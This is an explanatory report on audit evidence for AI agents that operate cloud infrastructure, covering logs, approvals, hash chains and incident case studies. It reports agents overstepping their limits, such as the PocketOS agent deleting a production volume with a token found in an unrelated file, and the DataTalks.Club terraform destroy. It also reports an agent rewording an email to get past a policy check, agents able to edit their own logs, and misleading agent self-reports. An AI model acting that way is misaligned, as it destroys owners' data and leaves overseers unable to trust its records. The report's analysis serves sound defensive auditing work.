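Even a log with both names shows only that the credentials allowed the action, not that someone with the authority to decide on the change approved it. In an invented case from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under the user's account, and the mail gateway logged the delivery. But the firm's policy requires its authorisation server, a separate system, to issue a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment. That server's complete log contains no such permission, so the firm's claim is false. Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which confirmation in an interface alone does not count as authorisation.

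For servers, this means that approval should cover particular actions with particular parameters, and that something other than the agent should record the approval. IaC can come close to this if the pipeline saves the plan the reviewer read and then applies that saved plan. Terraform will reject the plan if the state has changed in the meantime. The approval then covers those two servers with those settings. Many teams are less strict. If the code host still counts an approval after the author makes further edits, the approver may never have seen what went live.

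An agent's interface may also show the user the exact command for approval before it runs. But the user's answer is recorded in the agent's own files, and a user who has allowed all commands of a certain type doesn't approve each one individually. Nian and colleagues note that approvals, retries and fallbacks are often missing from the traces agents leave. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. An auditor who sees only the email that went out cannot tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the policy.

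Standing permissions would be better evidence if teams wrote them down and kept their history. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public code repositories. Fewer than 1% specified permissions, compared with 33% of the files that define pipelines on GitHub. Madatha warns that the program that detected permissions was fragile, and teams may set them elsewhere, so the gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

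### How long a transcript lasts

The prompt is usually the only direct evidence of what the person wanted, and by default it doesn't last long. According to *claude directory*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the program stores transcripts on the user's computer as unencrypted text and deletes them after 30 days. Users can change this period, turn transcripts off or delete all of a project's transcripts with one command. Claude Desktop sessions, however, are normally kept until someone sets a limit.

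The copy on Anthropic's servers is no substitute for a long-term record, because Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days, and some enterprise customers can opt for no retention at all. Enterprise customers can set a longer period, but Anthropic says this applies to chats, projects and artifacts, not to its Managed Agents product or to Claude Code sessions in the cloud.

Defaults vary between programs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, limits the disk space for each agent's sessions to 10 gigabytes and deletes sessions by age only if the user asks for it. A busy agent could still lose its old sessions, but the user couldn't predict when.

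Short retention makes sense for security. In July 2026 the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua covered complaints from Claude Code users whose transcripts had disappeared. Anthropic answered that transcripts can contain source code and credentials, so keeping them indefinitely is a security risk. An infrastructure agent's transcripts are especially risky because any password a command prints ends up in the file. A team that wants to keep them for a year has to remove the secrets first or guard the archive as carefully as it guards its passwords.

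Even a complete transcript can mislead an auditor about which instructions the agent still had. When a session outgrows the model's context window, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the summary may drop identifiers and constraints. Suppose the user's first message told the agent to leave the database alone. An auditor reading the full transcript would assume that the agent still had that instruction at step 200, but compaction at step 90 might have dropped it. The paper proposes recording, at every compaction, which identifiers and constraints survived.

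### Can the agent alter its own log?

On a laptop, an agent can often edit or delete the record of its own work. Only file permissions protect Claude Code's transcripts, and an agent that runs commands as the user has the user's permissions. It can therefore change the transcripts unless a sandbox or an access rule prevents it. The user can change them too.

The provider's log is harder to tamper with. A customer cannot edit CloudTrail's 90-day history, but an agent with administrator credentials could stop a trail or delete the stored copies, leaving only the 90-day history. The request to stop the trail would appear in that history for 90 days.

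The usual technical protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, the hash. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make finding a second text with the same hash impractical. In a log with three entries, for example, *e*₁ records listing the servers, *e*₂ records starting two servers, and *e*₃ records connecting them to the load balancer.

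1. The logging software computes a hash of the first entry, *h*₁ = H(*e*₁), and stores it with the entry.
2. For the second entry, it joins the previous hash to the new text and hashes both together: *h*₂ = H(*h*₁ + *e*₂).
3. The third entry works the same way, *h*₃ = H(*h*₂ + *e*₃), and so on for as long as the log grows.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored values.

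If someone later changes "start two servers" to "start one server", the recomputed *h*₂ no longer matches the stored one. But a person who controls the whole log can change the entry and then recompute *h*₂ and *h*₃, and the altered chain will pass the check. Removing entries from the end also leaves a valid chain.

The defence is to give the latest hash regularly to somebody outside. If the auditor has held the original *h*₃ since March, they can detect a rewritten chain because it ends in a different value. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes such values on a blockchain, though for many companies a storage account that belongs to another department would work as well. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator controls may reveal tampering but still requires the auditor to trust the operator.

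Recording each event takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a run with a thousand events would add about half a megabyte.

Teams that use IaC get much of this automatically. Git, the standard version control program, includes the hash of the previous revision in each new one, and every engineer who has downloaded the repository has a copy to compare. If an engineer rewrites the history, colleagues will soon notice that their copies no longer match. But unless the team requires signed revisions, Git takes the author's name from a setting that the author controls. Git also doesn't protect the approvals, which are stored in the code host's database.

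### True when written?

A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, but it cannot show that the entry was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to aider, an open-source coding agent, and making its harness write false records. The harness is the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and writes the record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

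Records can also be misleading without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the records omitted attempted actions but no changes to a system. Across all 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

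They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models made this assessment from the source code. Two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and no human checked the results for this property.

Their remedy is a second log, kept by a program outside the harness, that records everything passed between harness and model and the processes that ran. Comparing the two logs in both directions exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tests used coding tasks in a laboratory sandbox, but infrastructure teams already have a second log for part of their work, the one kept by the cloud provider. Each cloud command in an agent's transcript should have a matching entry in the provider's log, and each entry under the agent's identity should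 have a matching command. The prompt and the approval in the agent's interface have no second record unless the team creates one, for example by requiring a ticket first.

### The agent's own account

After the five-server job, the agent might report that both new servers are running and receiving traffic. It may have checked this, or inferred it from a command that returned no error. It may also have connected the servers to the wrong load balancer. Redpanda's *AI agent audit trails* calls such a report testimony from the actor that caused the problem, and recommends collecting the evidence with systems the agent cannot access. Redpanda sells data infrastructure for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but auditors apply the same rule to people when they check the invoices themselves instead of relying on a manager's statement that they are in order.

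Agents' reports also leave out details that matter to an operations team. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

Careful reading misses many problems in these records. Dai and colleagues gave records to language models and asked them what had happened and which passages supported their answers. The models overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers altered one item in a record, the best model noticed in 49% of cases and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered records. A panel of human readers noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records. A company that asks a second model or an engineer to read transcripts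 for signs of trouble should not expect to catch a carefully hidden omission.

### More reasoning than a commit message

An agent's transcript may explain the reasons for a change better than the records left by infrastructure as code. Many commit messages, the notes that accompany a revision in Git, contain little more than "increase web capacity", and a reviewer may approve with a single word. The plan shows exactly what Terraform will do, but nobody may have recorded why the team wanted five servers instead of one larger one. An agent's transcript might show that the agent looked at the traffic, considered a larger server and rejected it on cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log this kind of material, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions.

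The *Hearsay* experiment supports this argument by showing that finished code is poor evidence of why someone wrote it. Given the record of an agent's run, three models correctly identified the fault it had been fixing 91%, 74% and 81% of the time. Given only the finished code, none did so more than 17% of the time. The difference is large, although the true rates may be lower because human graders were stricter than the automatic ones. A real repository would also have included a commit message and perhaps a ticket to help explain the code.

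In *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, two of the company's engineers accept that companies rely on IaC today as their record for audits and rollbacks. But they expect policies and architecture documents to become the authoritative record, with the agent's execution trace linking the intent to the API calls and the checks that followed. IaC would become one output format among several.

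That would require traces that nobody can alter, which the defaults in late 2026 are far from providing. Even with better storage, the written reasoning can be incomplete, because a model can leave out something that influenced its choice, as can a person writing a commit message. A preserved transcript is still often the richer source on why particular steps were taken, and a team whose agent works through pull requests can attach the transcript and keep it alongside the commit history.

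### What auditors ask for

The main texts on change control do not mention one-off operations by agents, and none of them requires IaC. They specify the evidence needed and let the organisation choose the method.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls. Under criterion CC8.1, set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the company should authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes to infrastructure, data and software. In the more demanding version of the report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months, by sampling changes and asking for evidence of each. An IaC team can produce the full list of changes from its repository. A team whose agents work directly has to assemble that list from the provider's log, and under Claude Code's default settings the transcript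 of a change from ten months ago no longer exists.

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, is more specific. Under requirement 6.5.1 of version 4.0.1, every change to a production system needs a reason and a description, documentation of the security impact, approval by authorised parties, testing, and a procedure for returning to a secure state if the change fails. A prompt might supply the reason, but the other items exist only if someone asks for them. Under requirement 10.5.1, organisations must keep audit logs for twelve months, with the latest three months immediately available, so CloudTrail's 90-day history is too short without a trail.

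The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must use and many companies follow. Its control on the content of audit records, AU-3, lists what happened, when, where, the source, the outcome and the identities involved. CloudTrail records nearly all of that for an agent's API calls, although it may record the wrong identity. AU-3 does not require a reason. Reasons come under change control, CM-3, which requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with their security impact in mind, document the decision and keep the records. AU-9 requires audit information to be protected from unauthorised modification and deletion, so a text file in the engineer's home directory does not meet it.

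A direct operation can therefore satisfy these rules if a ticket describes the change and its risks, a second person approves the commands, and the logs are stored safely. Without the ticket and approval, a prompt typed into a terminal leaves good evidence of execution but little else.

The EU AI Act adds an AI-specific logging duty, but it will probably affect few infrastructure agents. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. This duty is not yet in force. According to Zhao, it applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Annex III includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas or electricity. An agent that adds web servers to an online shop would not normally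 qualify. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection of the logs, and Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Does approving one's own request count?

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it alone. NIST's control AC-5 is meant to make it harder for people to abuse legitimate access without an accomplice. If an engineer asks an agent for two servers and the same engineer approves the commands it displays, the duties are not segregated.

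PCI DSS requires that manual reviews of custom code involve someone other than the code's author. One could argue that an engineer who reviews an agent's commands meets this requirement on a literal reading, because the agent wrote them. The review is also useful, since the engineer may spot a wrong subnet or an oversized machine.

But the engineer's approval protects only against the agent's mistakes. An engineer who wanted to mine cryptocurrency on company servers would ask the agent for them and then approve the request. The agent acts on the engineer's instructions and with the engineer's credentials, and if it objects, the engineer can reword the request. An honest engineer who misunderstands what the site needs will also approve the wrong change, because the approval rests on the same misunderstanding as the prompt. There is no segregation of duties, because one person makes every decision.

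The company may still pass its audit. Under AC-5, each organisation decides which duties need separating, and NIST's stricter control, which requires two people for a change, is optional. The SOC 2 criteria allow alternative controls where segregation isn't practical, and PCI DSS makes a similar allowance for small teams. An engineer who works alone with Terraform and types "yes" to the plan has the same problem and would need the same alternatives, such as a weekly log review by a colleague.

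Agents can also weaken segregation of duties in teams that do use pull requests. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to edit the Terraform files, the agent opens the pull request under its own account, and the engineer approves it. This satisfies the code host's rule that a second account must approve the change, although only one person has been involved. When GitHub launched its own coding agent in May 2025, it announced that the developer who requested a pull request from the agent could not approve it. A team that connects some other agent through an ordinary account has to write that rule itself. Adding a second agent as the reviewer may catch more errors, but it doesn't add a second person if the same engineer controls both agents.

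## What happened when agents changed production systems directly?

An incomplete record may never matter if the change went well, but when an agent deletes a live database, the owner needs to know within minutes what it did, whose credentials it used, and whether a copy survives. Alexey Grigorev of the teaching site DataTalks.Club and Jer Crane of the software company PocketOS have published detailed accounts of how they found out. The only public information about an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services comes from anonymous employees' statements and the company's reply.

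### DataTalks.Club: an old state file and a `destroy` command

Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code on the evening of 26 February 2026 to move a website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

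Grigorev had recently changed computers, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. When the agent ran `plan` and `apply`, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to build everything again. He noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent why they were there and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them.

He then asked the agent to find the duplicates through the AWS command line and delete only those. While it worked, he copied over an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one it contained, which Grigorev did not notice. After deleting some resources through the command line, the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them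 the same way would be cleaner. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

`terraform destroy` deletes everything listed in the state file, so its effect depended on which file was in place:

| Moment | State file on the new computer | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first `apply` | None | Nothing |
| After the cancelled `apply` | A new file listing the duplicates | The duplicates |
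| After the agent unpacked the archive | The old file | The whole course platform |

The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers. It also deleted the automatic snapshots, the dated copies that Grigorev had expected to restore the database from.

The agent needed no unusual permission for this. It ran on Grigorev's computer with credentials that could delete the entire platform, and he switched on deletion protection for the database only afterwards. In his timeline, he also mentions an "auto-approve" command, which lets Terraform proceed without the usual typed "yes".

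Grigorev could reconstruct the night from several records. The agent's messages gave its reason for switching to `destroy`. AWS's list of database events showed that a backup had existed at 2 a.m., although he could no longer open it. AWS's support staff could see that the API request had also specified deleting the snapshots. But the clean-up became a disaster because one file on a laptop was replaced, and AWS's log does not cover that step.

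Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his AWS bill. The support staff found a snapshot that was invisible to him, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. While he waited, he rebuilt other parts of the infrastructure fairly quickly from the Terraform files and merged several load balancers into one, but the files could not recreate the students' homework.

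The data was recovered, although some of the coverage gave the impression that the loss was permanent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* lists a news article whose headline describes the records as "nuked in an instant", but the database's own description mentions the restored snapshot. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the recovery further down in the article.

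The agent was using an IaC tool when it did the damage, so the incident is not an argument for infrastructure as code. The agent's earlier deletions through the command line were clumsier, but they targeted particular resources. No one reviewed the plan before the agent ran `destroy`. A preview would have listed the course database among the resources to delete, and Grigorev had caught the earlier mistake by reading such a list. He blames himself for treating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy` as tasks he could delegate.

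His agents no longer run Terraform commands or write files. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Most of these safeguards would help just as much against a person's mistake. He points out that somebody can still switch off deletion protection from the command line, and an agent with the same credentials presumably could too.

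### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into mismatched credentials and chose to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk), though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

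The agent searched for an API token, which works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

Later accounts disagree about the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key. But Crane and Railway both identify it as a Railway token, and the command they both published calls Railway's API, so Smith is almost certainly mistaken.

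The two companies disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete a disk. He argues that every Railway token gives full control, because customers cannot limit one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account, the broadest level. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required.

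So Crane was wrong that narrower tokens did not exist. But the limits Abdelwahab describes for stored tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the production disk. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, which lets a user grant particular rights to an outside application.

The best evidence of what the agent did is the request, which Railway confirms receiving. Railway's API handled it like a request from any deployment script because the token was valid. Crane also published the agent's reply when he asked why it had done this. In it, the agent admits guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and lists the rules it had broken. An agent's account of its own actions is much weaker evidence than the request, though Crane presents this one as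 a confession.

The agent admits to breaking a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quotes forbids destructive *Git* commands, such as overwriting a project's revision history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud disk is at least as drastic, but the quoted wording does not cover it. The admission therefore overstates how clearly anyone had forbidden the deletion, which shows why such a text needs checking.

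Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces his message of 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirmed the recovery.

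Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Grigorev, too, could no longer see his backups after his database was deleted. Both customers got their recent data back because their providers had copies they could not see, but neither could have known beforehand that this would work.

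Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. This is also confirmed in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a Railway forum thread started by a customer, sungkhum. Crane wants further protections, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself and backups stored away from the original. He also argues that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard, because nothing forces the model to follow them.

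Managing the system through code would not have blocked this request, because a review process covers only the changes that people and agents submit to it. Even if PocketOS had defined every disk in Terraform and reviewed every plan, the token would still have been in that file, and the agent could have sent the same request.

### AWS Cost Explorer: agent error or access error?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'* (February 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make. Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

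The engineers' instructions to Kiro are not public. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees also said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

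In a blog post, Amazon rejected the claim that AI caused the event and blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a user or program can take on. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

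These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an engineer's role may have granted too much access and an agent using that role may also have chosen a drastic solution. In its blog post, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The company is right that the same role would have let a person delete it, but a person who knew that customers were using the service would probably have looked for another solution first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper reports no figures to support this.

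It is harder to establish whether there was another incident. Several employees told the Financial Times that an AI tool had been at the centre of an earlier disruption, and three of them named Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. In its first reply to the newspaper, Amazon referred to user error "in both instances" and said that the other incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later blog post, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". GeekWire presented this denial alongside the newspaper's report that Amazon had acknowledged the incident. In a statement to The Decoder for *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS also referred to safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural.

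There may have been two incidents, one of them only inside Amazon, so the company does not count it as affecting AWS. Amazon has not released its internal review of the December outage, which might settle what Kiro did. Outsiders therefore cannot establish what Kiro was asked to do, which commands it ran or exactly what permissions it had. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date.

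The service came back, and neither side mentions any lost data. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production and trained its staff. The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards afterwards fits poorly with the explanation of user error. That inference is weak, because peer review would also be a sensible response if the problem was an engineer with too many permissions.

### Cases since the summer of 2026

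In July 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's database in about ten minutes. Antipov (2026) retells the story in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent used Prisma, which manages a database's structure through a series of files called migrations, each making one change.

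The data was lost when the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a scratch database, which it empties and rebuilds from the migrations, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma reset all 22 tables and did not recreate two of them because they were missing from the outdated migrations. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. The harm was modest because the site was a personal project and the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

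This case complicates the advice to preview changes before making them. A Terraform plan changes nothing, but here a command for comparing database structures emptied the database. A developer who had approved all "read-only" commands might well have approved this one because its name sounded harmless.

The deletions at DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and this website happened in a similar way. Each command was valid and did what its documentation suggests, but the agent was wrong about what a state file, a disk identifier or a database address referred to. An outsider reading only the commands would have had the same difficulty, since a volume identifier doesn't show that a business depends on the volume.

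An AI agent's role in a case from October 2026 is disputed. Sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had deleted the finished season of a reality show from a production company's server. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reports that the programme director of the broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed human error and a backup that did not work. Landymore notes that the director's statement does not quite rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to edit the season again.

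Other recent stories show that newer models still delete files by mistake, but these involved people's own computers, not production systems. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that in September Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that in November an agent asked to renumber pages deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

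### Running an accident again

An incident happens once, so nobody can observe what the agent would have done if one circumstance had been different. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by rebuilding reported incidents offline. For each incident, they built two environments that were identical except for the hazard blamed in the report, and had current models do the same task in both.

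The main example is from July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to the report, the cause was a database that development work shared with the live site. In the reconstruction of this incident, the agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests wipes the production data. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. The models destroyed production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

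Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents, and the reported harm occurred at least once in 89% of them. Depending on the model, agents repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Of 72 incidents that had caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agents ran into an ordinary hazard while doing their assigned tasks.

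The experiment also supports the idea that agents often fail because they do not know what their actions will affect. When the researchers added a warning to each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database, harm fell for all five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it fell to 2%. Most of the harm remained when they instead added a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard. In practice, someone has to know about the hazard before they can write the warning.

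Every test environment contained a hazard that had already caused an agent to fail, so these percentages don't measure failure rates in everyday work. The researchers also had no access to the companies' logs and filled in missing details, such as the original instructions to the model, with neutral defaults. A successful replication therefore shows that the reported cause is enough to produce the harm, but doesn't prove that it did so at the company.

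### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Several groups have counted agent incidents, and their totals depend heavily on where they looked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Many describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. In 92 records, a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products for AI systems and benefits from a high number.

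*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub problem reports about coding agents, rather than news stories, and confirmed 547 safety failures, 170 of which involved data loss. That is 3.3% of the reports examined, but it is not the rate at which agents fail, because users rarely file a report when an agent changes a server correctly.

None of these collections includes the number of operations that went well, so they can't show whether direct operation is safer than infrastructure as code (IaC). Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carried out 600,000 one-off operations and caused 60 incidents, while IaC pipelines made 20,000 changes and caused 20. Direct operation would account for three times as many incidents, but its incident rate would be one in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the pipelines. Different totals could reverse that result. Kumar and colleagues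 say that their registry cannot support estimates of failure rates.

Among the records in their data in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that needed approval for their actions. This difference is not strong evidence for human approval, because it reflects how the cases became public at least as much as how the systems behaved. The approval group contained only two records of an actual attack or accident, and nearly all the others came from researchers reporting or demonstrating a weakness.

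*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also lists six stages an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Biases at these stages multiply. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of such incidents reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% if the chance is 50%. The PocketOS incident passed easily because the company's founder wrote a dramatic post that millions of people saw. The Cost Explorer outage became public two months after it happened because employees talked to a newspaper. An agent that quietly opens a firewall port or deletes a log nobody reads may not be detected at all.

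Studies of the older databases find the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, almost all in English, and that such data tends to reflect reporting behaviour more than what occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that large AI companies in English-speaking countries are overrepresented. The trend over time is unreliable too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI raises the number of reports, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting is probably the larger effect.

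Database entries can also overstate AI's role, so the bias does not always make agents look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found that two, including the Swedish television story, conflicted with their sources. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification of the Cost Explorer outage lists AI as the main cause, although the description above it reports Amazon's denial.

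After a series of outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026), citing the same newspaper, reported that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI. It also told Fortune that AWS had not been involved. Yet the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, presents AI-assisted code as the established cause of outages in both the shop and AWS.

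Cloud providers have logs that could partly show how many agent operations went well. AWS, for example, could count the changes that agents make through its own MCP servers and check how many were followed by a deletion, a restore or a support ticket. But that count would miss agents that work at the command line with an engineer's credentials, so even AWS does not know the total.

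## Does code contain a mistake or spread it?

The incidents show why some mistakes stay small and others destroy a whole platform, although counting them can't show which method fails more often. How much damage a change can do depends on a few conditions, most of which apply equally to a person, a script and an agent.

### What sets the blast radius

A program can delete only what its credential lets it delete. PocketOS lost a database because a token meant for web domains could also delete a disk. For the five-server job, an agent needs permission to list servers, start them and connect them to the load balancer, but not to delete anything. An administrator can limit these permissions to one network and one type of machine, and make the credential expire after an hour. The agent could still start 200 servers instead of two, so a cap on the number is also useful.

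IaC often needs broad credentials because Terraform has to create, change and delete everything in its files. Encore's *What Happens When You Give an AI Agent Your AWS Credentials* (2026) points out that Terraform exposes the provider's full API, with more than 1,500 resource types on AWS. A Terraform file can describe a private, encrypted database or a public, unencrypted one, and both are valid. Having an agent write Terraform therefore doesn't in itself reduce what the agent can break.

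Encore sells a framework in which developers can request a database but can't change its network settings, so it has a reason to find fault with the alternatives. Its criticism of automatic policy checks is still fair. The checks block only dangers somebody has thought of, so a rule against public databases may not cover a new kind of database that the agent starts using later. Encore makes the same complaint about narrow permissions, but less convincingly, because AWS refuses any request that an administrator hasn't allowed. The real drawback is that someone has to update the permissions whenever the agent gets a new kind of job.

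How far a mistake spreads also depends on how many resources one command covers. HashiCorp's *Workspace Best Practices* warns that any operation can affect other resources in the same state file. It recommends dividing resources among workspaces, each with its own state file, for example by separating an application's servers from its database. At DataTalks.Club, one `terraform destroy` deleted the whole course platform because one state file listed all of it. HashiCorp's *Best Practices for HCP Terraform Workspace size* suggests considering a split at about 5,000 objects, but that figure is about performance, and one mistake in a smaller workspace can still affect every object in it.

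The faster an operation runs, the more it can change before anyone notices a mistake. A person who deletes servers one by one in the web console may hear complaints after the third, but a script could have deleted every server on the list by then. Google's handbook on running large services calls automation "a force multiplier, not a panacea", and adds that multiplying a force doesn't make it more accurate. An agent is usually slower than a script, because the model has to generate each command, but much faster than a person.

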